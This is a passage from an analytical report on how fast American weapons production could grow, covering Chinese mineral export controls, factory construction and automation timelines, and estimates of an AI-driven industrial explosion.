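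Still, a serious interruption becomes likely when a missile has many such parts. Suppose it has 100, and each supplier has a 99% chance of getting through the year without one. If the interruptions are independent, the chance that none occurs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With two suppliers for every part, each able to meet the whole demand, the chance that no part has both suppliers interrupted that year is (1 − 0.01²)¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The real gain would be smaller, since two competing motor makers may well buy magnets from the same Chinese refinery.

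Many small suppliers have disappeared in the past two decades, according to *The Record Budgets and Missing Suppliers Shaping America's Munitions Ramp* (Andersen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026), a November podcast from the website War on the Rocks. In it, the US Army's comptroller and two company executives debate whether China's control of minerals could halt American munitions production. The main contractors often can't tell whether it could, because they know their direct suppliers but not who supplies those companies. Pillsbury, a law firm, advises contractors at every tier to trace their materials back through refining to the mine.

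AI could match parts lists, invoices and customs records across thousands of firms to find where several supposedly separate suppliers depend on the same refinery. But companies would first have to hand over the records, and many regard their suppliers' names as trade secrets.

### China's export controls

China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in 2023, in response to American controls on advanced chips. It added antimony in 2024 and tungsten in early 2025. Several stricter measures followed, and a trade truce has since suspended some of them.

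| Announced | Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of dual-use goods (with civilian and military uses) to US military users | In force |
| December 2024 | General ban on dual-use gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
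| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, and for some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's October 2025 measures would have required a licence even for trade between two other countries if a magnet, or a product containing one, had as little as 0.1% Chinese dysprosium or terbium. Rhodium doubts that China could enforce this everywhere but thinks the threat of selective enforcement might be enough to influence other governments. China paused the measures for a year after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It made a similar two-month extension for gallium, germanium and antimony on 24 November.

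The truce helps American civilian firms much more than it helps weapons makers. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on exports to US military users remains in place. In June 2026, China also added ten American companies to its export control list, including MP Materials, the firm that is supposed to supply replacements for Chinese magnets. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* calls the move largely symbolic for magnet exports but predicts that it will make American rare-earth projects slower and more expensive.

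### What buyers have lost so far

The magnet shortage hit civilian factories first. Ford stopped making one of its cars in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets. Urbanski writes that the shortage nearly idled production lines at German car suppliers and halted production of Tesla's Optimus robot. A shortage of cheap chips can do similar damage. Honda cut its North American output in late 2025 after China blocked exports from a plant belonging to the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia.

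The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that one military supplier of drone parts had delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for magnets from outside China, and that a seller had offered another military supplier samarium at 60 times the usual price.

However, obsolete parts, scarce rocket motors and faulty machinery contributed more to America's slow weapons production after 2022 than minerals did. This may be because manufacturers had stocks of materials, or bought components whose eventual military use China could not trace. A much larger production drive would use up those stocks sooner. Urbanski reports that more than 80,000 components in some 1,900 American weapons systems depend on minerals under China's control, though the figure doesn't show how many of them have substitutes.

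### The American response

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, becoming the company's largest shareholder with a potential stake of about 15%. The Pentagon also guaranteed a minimum price for the company's neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals, for ten years. The guarantee may matter more than the investment, because China could otherwise cut prices and drive a new producer out of business. MP Materials plans to use the deal to raise its magnet capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, with a second plant due to start in 2028.

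Penny Langford, writing for the mining publisher Skillings, reports that the Pentagon has since committed over $1 billion in conditional loans for rare-earth processing and magnets.

The government has also tried to force contractors to change suppliers. American law already restricts the Pentagon's purchases of certain Chinese magnets, tungsten and tantalum. From 1 January 2027 the restrictions will cover mining too, so they will apply even to an American magnet made from Chinese ore. In July 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which the Pentagon would stop issuing waivers on 1 January 2027, according to Manufacturing Dive.

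Contractors had already asked for a delay because no Western supplier was producing enough (Adamas Intelligence's *U.S. defense contractors seek second DFARS delay*). Less than a month before the deadline, Pentagon officials told large contractors that they would still grant waivers in urgent cases, after suppliers had warned that they could not deliver missiles, munitions and engines using only domestic and allied materials. Bloomberg first reported the decision on 4 December, and shares in MP Materials fell by as much as 9% (Al-Eqtisadiah, 2026).

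Without the waivers, some production lines might stop in January, but each waiver takes a customer away from the new mines and magnet plants that the government is paying for. Even with a waiver, a contractor may be unable to get Chinese dysprosium, because China bans exports for military use.

### Ways around a shortage

**Stockpiles** work fastest, since the material is already there. Congress gave the National Defense Stockpile $2 billion in July 2025. How long a stock lasts depends on how far production rises:

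months of cover = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly supply still arriving)

Suppose the government holds enough of a metal for 24 months of normal use. If weapons output doubles and supply falls to half its former level, the stock lasts 24 ÷ (2 − 0.5) = 16 months. That might be long enough to build a magnet plant quickly, but it is far too short to open an average rare-earth mine. The form of the stock also matters. Dysprosium oxide is little use to a country without magnet makers, whereas finished motors can go straight into missiles without requalification if the design hasn't changed.

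**Substitutes** usually perform worse. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy per unit of volume as neodymium magnets, so a fin motor that used them would be larger and heavier. The extra weight would change the missile's balance, and engineers would probably have to repeat flight tests as well as tests of the motor. Samarium-cobalt could replace some neodymium magnets, but samarium is also among the seven metals whose export China has controlled since April 2025.

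**Recycling** gives refiners a source of metal that needs no mine, and American law makes exceptions for some recycled materials. Refiners can purify the metal to the usual standard, so the weapon shouldn't need to change, though the new supplier still has to qualify. The main limit is the supply of scrap. If magnets last ten years and demand has been growing by 8% a year, recycling every magnet now reaching the end of its life would meet only 46% of present demand.

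**Allied supply** is the most complete answer, but it is slow. After China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, the Japanese government invested in an Australian producer, Lynas, and paid for recycling and substitutes. Even with money, strong engineering firms and a clear reason to act, Japan took about a decade to cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from roughly 90% to 60%, though a government at war could surely move faster. Material from an ally must also pass qualification, even when it is chemically identical to the Chinese product.

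**Redesign with AI** could save much of the engineers' time, but the new part would still have to be qualified. Materials Nexus, a British company, announced in 2024 that its AI had helped it design a magnet without rare earths in three months. Suppose engineers need 12 months to redesign a part and 18 to qualify it. If AI cuts the redesign to one month, the total falls from 30 months to 19, assuming a factory can already make the new part. Since test facilities are limited, governments would gain most by starting with components that many weapons share, and by qualifying alternatives before a crisis.

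Designers of new weapons can avoid some of these delays by choosing ordinary parts from the start, as drone makers do. But an AI looking for the cheapest and most available components would probably choose Chinese ones unless engineers told it not to.

### Why minerals might still not limit growth for long

The researcher Damon Binder has estimated how much worsening ore would slow an economy in which robots and AI do all the work. He uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. He then assumes that mines need more equipment, since poorer ore means digging and crushing more rock.

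Among metals, depletion matters most for copper. Today's mines work ore with about 0.5% copper. Binder expects the next deposits to contain about 0.37% in an economy twice the size, and about 0.25% in one five times the size. At 0.25%, producing a tonne of copper would take twice as much equipment as it does now. Iron is so plentiful that its depletion hardly matters. Across all metals, depletion over the first few doublings lowers the economy's growth rate from 0.79 a year to about 0.77, which raises its doubling time from 10.6 months to 10.8. Oil would be a much tighter limit, and Binder expects such an economy to need other sources of energy.

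Known rare-earth reserves would last over 200 years at the present rate of mining. Dysprosium is scarcer, but an automated economy could process huge amounts of ore to get it and discard the rest.

Binder's estimate is consistent with the present shortages because it concerns the cost of extracting minerals once an economy has the right mix of industries. It leaves out borders and export bans, and assumes that mines, refineries and magnet plants grow in step with everything else. There is plenty of ore in the ground today, but weapons makers face a shortage of refineries outside China.

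The estimate depends on building quickly. Rare-earth mines outside China have an average lead time of eight years. At Binder's rate, output would double nine times in that period, an increase of about 500-fold. An economy could not grow that much before its next mine opened. When Binder adds construction delays, he assumes an average wait of six months before new structures come into use. Robots might dig and build that fast, but a government would also have to approve mines in months, and Stibnite's permits took nine years.

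## How fast can weapons factories be built and automated today?

Even quick weapons factory projects today usually take 15 to 18 months to produce anything, and then another year or more to reach their planned production rate. Binder assumes a much shorter delay, with new structures coming into use after six months on average.

### The steps of a factory project

To build a weapons factory, a company needs a power connection and permits for the land, the building, emissions and, at many plants, explosives. Contractors put up the structure while other firms make the metal-cutting machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines. During commissioning, engineers install the machines and make trial parts until the results meet specifications.

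| Step | Rough time for a large plant | What can happen alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | A few months to two years | Detailed design, machine orders |
| Power connection | Under a year, or two to four years if the site needs a new large transformer | Permits, structure, machine tools |
| Structure | 8 to 15 months | Power connection, machine tools |
| Machine tools | 3 to 6 months for standard machines, 12 to 24 for large or custom ones | Permits, structure |
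| Commissioning | 2 to 6 months | Hiring and training |
| First output to full output | 1 to 3 years | Building further lines |

Suppose permits take 4 months, the structure 12, the power connection 15, the machine tools 18 and commissioning 4. Done one after another, these steps would take 53 months. If the company orders its machines and power equipment on the first day, before it has its permits, the rule becomes:

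time to first output = longest of (permits + structure, power, machine tools) + commissioning

This gives 18 + 4 = 22 months. Halving the permit time would save nothing, because the company would still be waiting for its machines. Halving the machines' delivery time would save only two months, because the building would not be ready until month 16. Ordering the machines early saves far more than either, but the company loses money if officials refuse the permit or the design changes.

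### Four factories

| Plant | Announced | First output | Planned rate | Rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Shanghai (cars) | July 2018 | December 2019 | 500,000 a year | About 480,000 in 2021 |
| Anduril Arsenal-1, Ohio (Fury drones) | January 2025 | July 2026 | 50 a year, later 150 | One aircraft by late July 2026 |
| Rheinmetall, Unterlüß (155 mm shells) | Ground-breaking in February 2024 | Spring 2025 (test production) | 350,000 a year | 140,000 forecast for 2026 |
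| Lockheed Martin, Camden expansion (PAC-3 MSE) | Agreement in January 2026, building plan in November | Existing lines already running | About 2,000 a year, to be reached over seven years | 600 to 650 a year |

Tesla's Shanghai plant is the usual example of fast construction. The company counted 168 working days, or a little under eight months, from its permits to a finished plant. But it signed its agreement with the city in July 2018 and delivered the first cars at the end of December 2019, so construction took less than half of that time. Tesla was also building a car it already made in California, with a helpful city government and plenty of parts suppliers nearby. The plant made about 140,000 cars in 2020 and came close to its planned rate a year later.

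Anduril's Arsenal-1, near Columbus, Ohio, is the nearest American equivalent in weapons. Its first product is the Fury, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside fighter aircraft. Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio* reports that the first Ohio-built Fury left the line on 27 July 2026, 557 days after Anduril announced the plant. Defense One's *Anduril* (2026) reports that production had started in March, earlier than the July date the company had promised.

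Like Tesla, Anduril was moving an existing product to a new site. It had already built Furies elsewhere and trained the first 30 or so Ohio workers in California, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). The Fury uses a business-jet engine, and the company says 94% of its components are commercially available.

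Anduril also began production before the whole site was finished. Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* (2026) describes the Fury building as the first of seven, and WYSU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026) reports that even this building was incomplete when the first aircraft came out. Hiring is ahead of plan, as Arsenal-1 had more than 300 employees in October, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026), against a target of 250 by the end of the year. The first aircraft took about four months, and Anduril has not yet shown that it can reach its initial goal of roughly one a week.

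Rheinmetall, a German arms maker, broke ground on its Unterlüß shell plant in February 2024. The original plan was to build the plant in about 12 months, with capacity for 50,000 shells in the first year, 100,000 in the second, and eventually 200,000 (ASDNews, *Shoring Up National Security Preparedness*, 2024). Test production began about 15 months after the ground-breaking (Fiorenza, *Rheinmetall opens 155 mm artillery shell plant in Unterlüß*, 2025).

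By then the company had become more ambitious. Rheinmetall (2025) forecast 140,000 shells in 2026 and up to 350,000 in 2027, for an investment of almost €500 million instead of about €300 million. In March 2026 its chief executive, Armin Papperger, still expected 140,000 in 2026 but lowered the 2027 forecast to 250,000, which was still more than originally planned, according to LSEG's *Full Year 2025 Rheinmetall AG Earnings Call* (2026).

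Actual output at Unterlüß is harder to establish. Rheinmetall's *From Unterlüß to the Ukraine* (2026) announced the plant's first deliveries to Ukraine in July. The order was for a "low five-figure number" of shells and was more than half complete. The German army is meant to be the plant's main customer, so total output is probably higher.

Rheinmetall's other projects have gone both much faster and much slower than Unterlüß. The company built a facility for the Gepard anti-aircraft gun's ammunition and started deliveries six months after signing the contract, according to a press release on PresseBox, though it already made ammunition of that calibre. Its planned 155 mm plant in Ukraine faces shutdown after more than two and a half years without producing a shell, according to GAU's *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026). Missile attacks on Ukraine create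 problems that a factory in Lower Saxony doesn't face, but the difference is still a reason not to treat Unterlüß as the normal pace.

Lockheed Martin is expanding plants that are already operating. It will spend $420 million over five years at Camden, Arkansas, and add 650 jobs to the current 1,100 or so, according to American Machinist's *Lockheed Increasing Missile Capacity, Again* (2026). Camden's previous expansion for PAC-3 took about three years.

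Camden depends on parts from Grand Prairie, Texas, where Lockheed is spending another $300 million. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Lockheed invests $300M in Texas plant to feed missile surge* that the company recently added more than 30 precision machines there and expected to install nearly 100 more by the end of 2026. It is turning 85,000 square feet of offices into factory floor, which saves some of the time a new building would take. Hadrian, a Californian start-up, is supplying 24 automated machines that should be running by early 2027, a little over a year after the two firms signed a preliminary agreement.

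New plants don't seem to produce their first weapon much sooner than they did in the Second World War. Willow Run took almost 17 months from ground-breaking to its first bomber, and the recent plant at Unterlüß took 15 months to reach test production of a far simpler product. Factories tend to become well known because they were fast, so the typical wait today is probably longer than these cases suggest.

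### From first output to full output

A new production line usually makes many bad parts. Its yield is the share of output that meets specifications, and small losses at each operation add up. If a part goes through ten operations and 98% of parts survive each one, the overall yield is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Raising each operation to 99.5% would bring it to 95%. Engineers raise yield by tracing each fault to its cause, such as a worn tool, uneven furnace or loose fixture, then fixing it and running more parts. The Mesquite shell plant had still produced no acceptable shell bodies almost two years after it opened.

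Weapons makers must also wait for qualification. In July 2026, Lockheed Martin described a Rheinmetall rocket motor factory at Unterlüß as nearing completion. Papperger expects to spend 2027 qualifying the rocket artillery and to make the first larger sales in 2028. Building the factory faster would do little to shorten the year of qualification.

Deliveries of ordinary shells can also be delayed at lot acceptance, when the customer checks samples from a batch before taking the rest. Rheinmetall warned in November 2026 that delays at this stage would push some of its artillery ammunition sales into 2027, according to a company notice carried by Börse Online. The notice does not link the delays to Unterlüß in particular.

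### Programmed arms

China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, about nine times the United States' 32,200, according to Andreas Urbanski's commentary for RUSI. The difference per factory worker is much smaller because China has several times as many factory workers.

Most industrial robots are arms programmed to repeat a fixed path inside a fenced cell, where a fixture holds every part in the same position. They can weld or lift all day with great precision, but Defense One notes that today's factory robots are hard to adapt to new tasks and can't detect when they are out of line or have made a mistake. Some newer arms use cameras to correct for small differences in position, but engineers still have to set them up for each new job.

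A robot cell's fixtures, grippers, fencing and programming often cost more than the arm, so the cell pays for itself only if it does the same job many times. Car plants easily have enough repetition, as do shell plants, where machines forge and cut large numbers of identical steel bodies, but most missile lines make too few missiles. A cell that did a five-minute job on each of the 650 PAC-3 MSE interceptors made in a year would work for only 54 hours. At 2,000 interceptors, it would work for 167 hours, or about a month of single shifts.

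The Fury production line at Anduril's Arsenal-1 factory has about 22 workstations and started with no automation. John Malone, who runs production of the company's autonomous aircraft, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a massive robot for installing wings would be very hard to change later. Everything on the line is easy to move, and Anduril plans to look for jobs to automate once output has risen.

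Mesquite, by contrast, shows the danger of installing specialised equipment that turns out not to suit the product. Blaming automation itself for the plant's failure would be unfair, because nobody can forge shell bodies by hand.

### General-purpose robots

A general-purpose robot would use cameras, touch and AI to take on new tasks without a new work cell. Many companies give these robots a human shape so that they can use existing tools and workstations. If they worked well, a factory could reassign them from one weapon to another almost as easily as it reassigns people, so they would suit short production runs much better than fixed robot arms do.

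Production of humanoid robots is growing from a small base. Urbanski reports that the Chinese firms Unitree and AgiBot each sold more than 5,000 in 2025, while all American makers together sold fewer than 500. Unitree's founder has since spoken of shipping up to 20,000 in 2026, which would still be less than a tenth of the ordinary industrial robots China installs in a year.

Unitree launched its small R1 humanoid in 2025 at $5,900 and sold its larger G1 from about $16,000, but these models mostly went to laboratories, schools and shows. Humanoids strong enough for factory work usually cost several times more. Urbanski estimates that Western firms' robot parts cost nearly three times as much as Chinese firms' parts.

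Measured results from humanoid robots in factories are still scarce, and most come from the robots' makers. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had helped build more than 30,000 cars at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Over about 1,250 hours, they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture, or about one every 50 seconds. This was production work, but it was a single repetitive task of a kind that fixed robot arms have done for decades.

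UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its humanoid factory robots were 30 to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain jobs such as stacking boxes. But a robot that works at 40% of human speed can do as much in a 20-hour day as a person does in an eight-hour shift.

Urbanski also cites a Stanford finding that AI robots fail nine out of ten everyday tasks. Factories are much tidier than homes, and engineers can simplify the work, so this figure probably overstates how often robots would fail on a production line. Still, it suggests that a humanoid couldn't simply replace an experienced missile assembler. But AI for robots is improving quickly, and results from 2025 may already understate what the newest models can do.

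### What people still do by hand

Workers still do much of the final assembly of missiles and military aircraft. They route cables through tight spaces, connect plugs, seat rubber seals and check that nothing has shifted. Cables and seals bend, so they may not be in the same place each time a robot reaches for them, and a badly seated connector may look fine until the missile fails. Short runs and frequent design changes also make it hard to justify a special machine for each task.

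Work with explosives is only partly automated, although the danger is a strong reason to remove people. Manufacturers already mix many propellants by remote control, with the operators in another building, and shell-filling lines are often highly automated. But workers still trim propellant, fit igniters and inspect finished motors, among other jobs, particularly where volumes are low. A robot for this work must not create sparks or static electricity, and it must stop safely if it grips something badly. Changing an approved process may also require a new safety review and requalification.

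An accident at Rheinmetall's plant in Murcia, Spain, cost the company more than €200 million in sales in 2025. Explosives can hold up products that are otherwise easy to make. Papperger told analysts that the warhead and booster were the most critical parts of the company's attack drone, while the electronics and structure were not a bottleneck.

### What AI could speed up now

AI could help most with the information work around a factory. It can compare floor plans, simulate the flow of parts and update the construction schedule when a delivery slips. Better planning would also reduce the risk of ordering machines early, which saved 31 months in the earlier example. Papperger mostly blames delays in Rheinmetall's orders on customers' limited capacity to handle them, so procurement offices could probably benefit from some of the same help.

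AI can draft permit applications and find missing documents before an official does. It could also help officials review the applications. Public consultations and objections would still take time, as they did for the Stibnite mine.

Machine programming is a better target for AI. Somebody has to turn each drawing into cutting paths, choose the tools and speeds, and check that nothing will collide. AI can do much of this and test the result in simulation. It could also write the programs for robot arms, which would make small production runs cheaper to automate, though the arm would still need the right gripper and fixture.

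During commissioning, AI could search sensor data for the cause of bad parts and suggest which setting to change next. If a plant needs 40 trials to reach an acceptable yield and AI cuts that to 10, the plant could save months. But each remaining trial uses steel, machine time and inspection, and AI can't make a forge heat up or a propellant harden much faster than the process allows.

AI could also coach new workers. Defense One cites forecasts that the United States would need at least seven years to build the skilled workforce for its manufacturing plans. Rheinmetall received more than 300,000 job applications and reports no trouble recruiting, so the shortage is worse in some places than in others.

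Machine tools are a bigger obstacle to building factories quickly than curing concrete. Ordinary concrete gains most of its strength in the first week and normally reaches its design strength after about 28 days, and builders can avoid some of the wait by using ready-made sections. Machine tool makers need large castings, accurately ground surfaces, bearings and electronic controls, and they have to align each finished machine to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. A government could order more machine tools in advance, but a sudden rush of orders would first lengthen the queue, because the makers would have to expand their own factories, which also need machine tools.

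## How fast could factories run by robots copy themselves?

Machine tools make the parts for other machine tools, so a large enough set of factories could in principle build a second set like itself. Today the second set would also need its own workers, whom factories can't produce. If robots and AI did all the work, the two sets could build two more, those four could build another four, and so on. This rapid, compounding growth of physical output without human labour is called an industrial explosion, and its doubling time is how long output takes to double.

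The millions of interceptors and billions of drones that Aschenbrenner describes depend on this kind of growth. The two main estimates put the doubling time at about a year, compared with a few decades for the American economy today. Both are for an economy that has already automated its industry, so neither applies to the first few years after AGI arrives.

### What gets copied

A robot that assembles other robots needs a continuing supply of parts. Its motors need copper wire and magnets, the wire needs a smelter, and the smelter needs a mine and a power station. The whole network of mines, power stations, factories and robots copies itself, so no single machine in it has to be able to make another like itself.

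In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that moves around a store of parts and builds whatever its instructions describe. Given instructions for building itself, it builds a second machine and gives it a copy of the instructions. In 1980 a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon based on this idea. A "seed" of about 100 tonnes would land, dig up lunar soil for materials and build a copy of itself in about a year. The group thought the factory could make at least 90% of its own mass but would have to import some light parts that are hard to make, such as electronics, from Earth.

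Imported parts can limit the whole network's growth. If each new factory needs 5% of its parts from outside and the outside supplier can't expand, the network stops growing once it uses everything the supplier makes. American missile makers depend on Chinese magnets in a similar way.

### Two routes to one year

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through phone cameras and advising them. Robots then take over the physical work, and the network of factories can copy itself. In the last stage, very small machines build things even faster, since small objects generally take less time to build than large ones.

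Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold. Coaching might double the output of the average worker, better management might triple that of the average firm, and office workers displaced by AI might double the number of manual workers. These gains multiply to 12 (2 × 3 × 2), which they round to 10. A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests the tenfold increase could take only a few years.

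Tenfold is probably too high, because output also depends on machines, and even perfect advice would not make a forge heat steel faster. The gains may also overlap, since better workers are part of the reason some firms outperform others. Data in Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) imply that running every American plant 168 hours a week would only slightly more than double the output of existing equipment. The rest of the tenfold rise would require new machines or ways to make the old ones work several times faster.

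For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. One divides the value of manufacturers' physical capital by the value they add each year. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take 5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years to add as much value as its capital is worth. (The article gives both amounts in billions, which must be a mistake, but the ratio is the same.) Better management by AI might cut this time by a factor of two to four, which would bring it to about a year or less.

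The other method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and the robot might do six times as much by working day and night and matching the best workers. Its work would be worth $240,000 a year, enough to cover its cost in five months. But doubling the robot population that quickly would require building new factories within weeks, which would be extremely expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. They then halve it because they assume that half the cost of building a robot pays for human cognitive work that AI could do almost for free.

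The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both one-year estimates depend on a guess that AI would at least halve the time. The first method also treats everything factories make, including food and medicines, as if it could become factory equipment, and leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and at the end of an appendix they settle on "a few years" instead of one. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

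Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. If the cost halves with every three doublings of output, which is their figure for the economy as a whole, and the first three doublings take a year each, then the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. Output would become infinite after 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years, so something must slow growth before then. They guess from animals that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Animals are only weak evidence about factories, but they show that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly.

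### Growth in an economy with two industries

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, avoids many of these guesses by using input-output tables, which record what industries buy from each other. Binder explains that the economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and that American military planners later used it to study how quickly industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

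An imaginary economy with two industries shows how to calculate a growth rate from such tables. Each machine in a steel mill makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a machine shop makes two new machines a year, using 10 tonnes of steel for each. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

If the economy has 100 machines and puts half in each industry, the mills make 50 × 20 = 1,000 tonnes of steel. The shops turn this into 100 new machines while 10 old ones wear out, so the stock grows at a rate of 90%, or 0.9 a year. No other split does better. With more machines in the shops, the shops run short of steel, and with more in the mills, steel piles up unused. The best rate, 0.9, is the Von Neumann growth rate of this economy. If new machines start work at once, the doubling time is:

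doubling time = ln(2) ÷ g = 0.693 ÷ 0.9 = 0.77 years, or about nine months

An economy that starts with the wrong mix grows much more slowly at first. If only 10 of its 100 machines are in steel mills, it makes 200 tonnes of steel, enough for 20 new machines. Ten machines wear out, so it gains only 10. It has to build more mills before it can approach its best rate.

Binder's calculation covers 398 American industries, plus one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. For each industry:

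output = materials that other industries use up + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use

For all industries together, this becomes x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials an industry uses, D the equipment it wears out and B the equipment it must own. A computer then finds the growth rate g at which some mix of industries produces exactly what it needs.

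### Binder's estimate

In Binder's central case, a robot costs $30,000, works almost around the clock and replaces about four workers. Factories also run day and night, with realistic stops for maintenance. This gives the rate of 0.79 a year to which he also applied his estimate of mineral depletion. Each row below adds an assumption to the rows above it:

| Assumption | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
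|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing have to be paid for | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New buildings come into use after six months on average, other equipment after one | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Consumption makes the largest difference. A government in an arms race could hold it down, and growth would then be closer to 0.59.

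Binder's tables show that growth would slow considerably if robots and chips cost ten times as much, although he claims the effect would not be significant. With robots at $300,000 and ten times as much computing per worker, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and doubling takes 18 months instead of 11. That would still be far faster than any large economy has ever grown.

All these figures are for factories that keep the production methods of 2017. Binder estimates that if factories changed their methods without inventing anything new, they would grow at a rate of 1 to 2 a year, doubling every four to eight months. Firms could stop building offices and putting cabs on vehicles that nobody drives. They could build cheap equipment that wears out quickly, because a machine built to last 30 years does most of its work after the economy has outgrown it. They could also return to older methods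 that used more workers and fewer machines, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, since robot labour would be cheap.

Leaving out things that only human workers need is the safest of these changes to assume, and it alone raises growth to about 0.88, even with construction delays. The estimates for cheaper equipment are much less certain, because the AI model Claude supplied the limits on how far each kind of equipment could be cut down, with no measurements to support them.

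### Waiting for new factories

Delays cost more in a fast-growing economy, because a machine that sits in an unfinished factory could have been helping to build others. Suppose that each unit of equipment produces r new units a year, and that a new unit comes into use τ years after the economy has spent the resources on it. The stock of equipment, K, then grows according to:

dK/dt = r × K(t − τ)

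If K grows steadily at a rate g, the stock τ years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gτ). Dividing both sides by today's stock gives:

g = r × e^(−gτ)

Since g appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to guess a value and correct it. With r = 0.8 and a delay of half a year, a guess of 0.6 gives 0.8 × e^(−0.3) = 0.593. Putting 0.593 back into the formula gives 0.595, and repeating this step leads to an answer of about 0.594.

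| Average delay | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months |

Delays also reduce the benefit of more productive machines. With a two-year delay, doubling r from 0.8 to 1.6 shortens the doubling time from 22 months to 15. Without any delay, the same increase in r would halve the doubling time. Cutting the delay from two years to one would help almost as much as making every machine twice as productive.

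The average delay between using a component and getting output from it is shorter than the whole construction project, because builders use up materials gradually. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates this delay at about half the construction time. If a weapons factory takes 15 to 18 months to produce anything, its average component would therefore wait eight or nine months, and the slow climb to full output would lengthen the delay. If the average delay for all industries is about a year, output doubles every 17 months. Slow construction is therefore a poor reason to dismiss an industrial explosion altogether.

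The delay before new factories open is a much better reason to expect a slow start. The formula assumes that projects of every age are already under way, so some factories are always about to open. But when the first builders break ground, no earlier projects are close to finishing, so with a two-year delay they get no new capacity for two years.

### The first years

The American economy is like the two-industry economy with too few steel mills. Machinery makes up about 1% of its output but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix. Metals would rise from less than 1% to 7%, and construction from 5% to 20%. The country has plenty of houses, shops and offices, but they are of little use for making robots.

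In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the quickest way to move from today's mix of industries to the fastest-growing mix without reducing anyone's consumption. Machinery and metal output double within months because both start small. Energy takes the longest of the important industries because it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment, so Binder uses it as a rough measure of the whole economy.

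Energy output takes 2.4 years to double if new plants open without delay, and about four years if the average delay is four to six months. The next doubling takes only about two years. By the fourth year the economy has more than 20 million robots. Scrapping unneeded buildings and machines for their parts would save a few months at most. If the country reinvests only 30% of its output and the average delay is a year, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

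The model optimistically assumes a planner who knows what every industry will need and never buys the wrong machine. Real expansions, such as those at Willow Run and Mesquite, have been far less orderly. Binder also counts time only from the point when AI and robots can already do every job. Companies would first have to design the robots and open the factories that make them, though they may have done much of this before AGI arrives.

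### Energy

With today's methods, energy would also limit how long this growth could last. Binder estimates that building an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil. Coal and gas would last longer, and a government in an arms race would probably burn them despite the damage to the climate. An economy run entirely on solar power with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 a year, and one run on nuclear power at 0.50, so either would double in about a year and a half. Four hours of storage would not keep a factory running through the night, so the solar figure is somewhat too high.

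Better solar power could remove much of this limit. A power system's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to make it. If the payback time is T years, an economy that depends on the system can't grow faster than 1/T a year. Large solar farms now have a payback time of about a year.

Binder sketches a much lighter system, with panels of thin plastic film that last one year instead of 25, iron-based batteries and 1,000 km of power lines. It would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Once he includes the energy needed to build the factories, and transport and construction delays, energy supply could double no faster than every ten days to a month, depending on the design.

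This limit accounts only for energy, and robots or chips might well take longer to multiply. The system also needs solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. For weapons production in the next several years, it matters more that a new factory can wait two to four years for a large transformer.

### Chips

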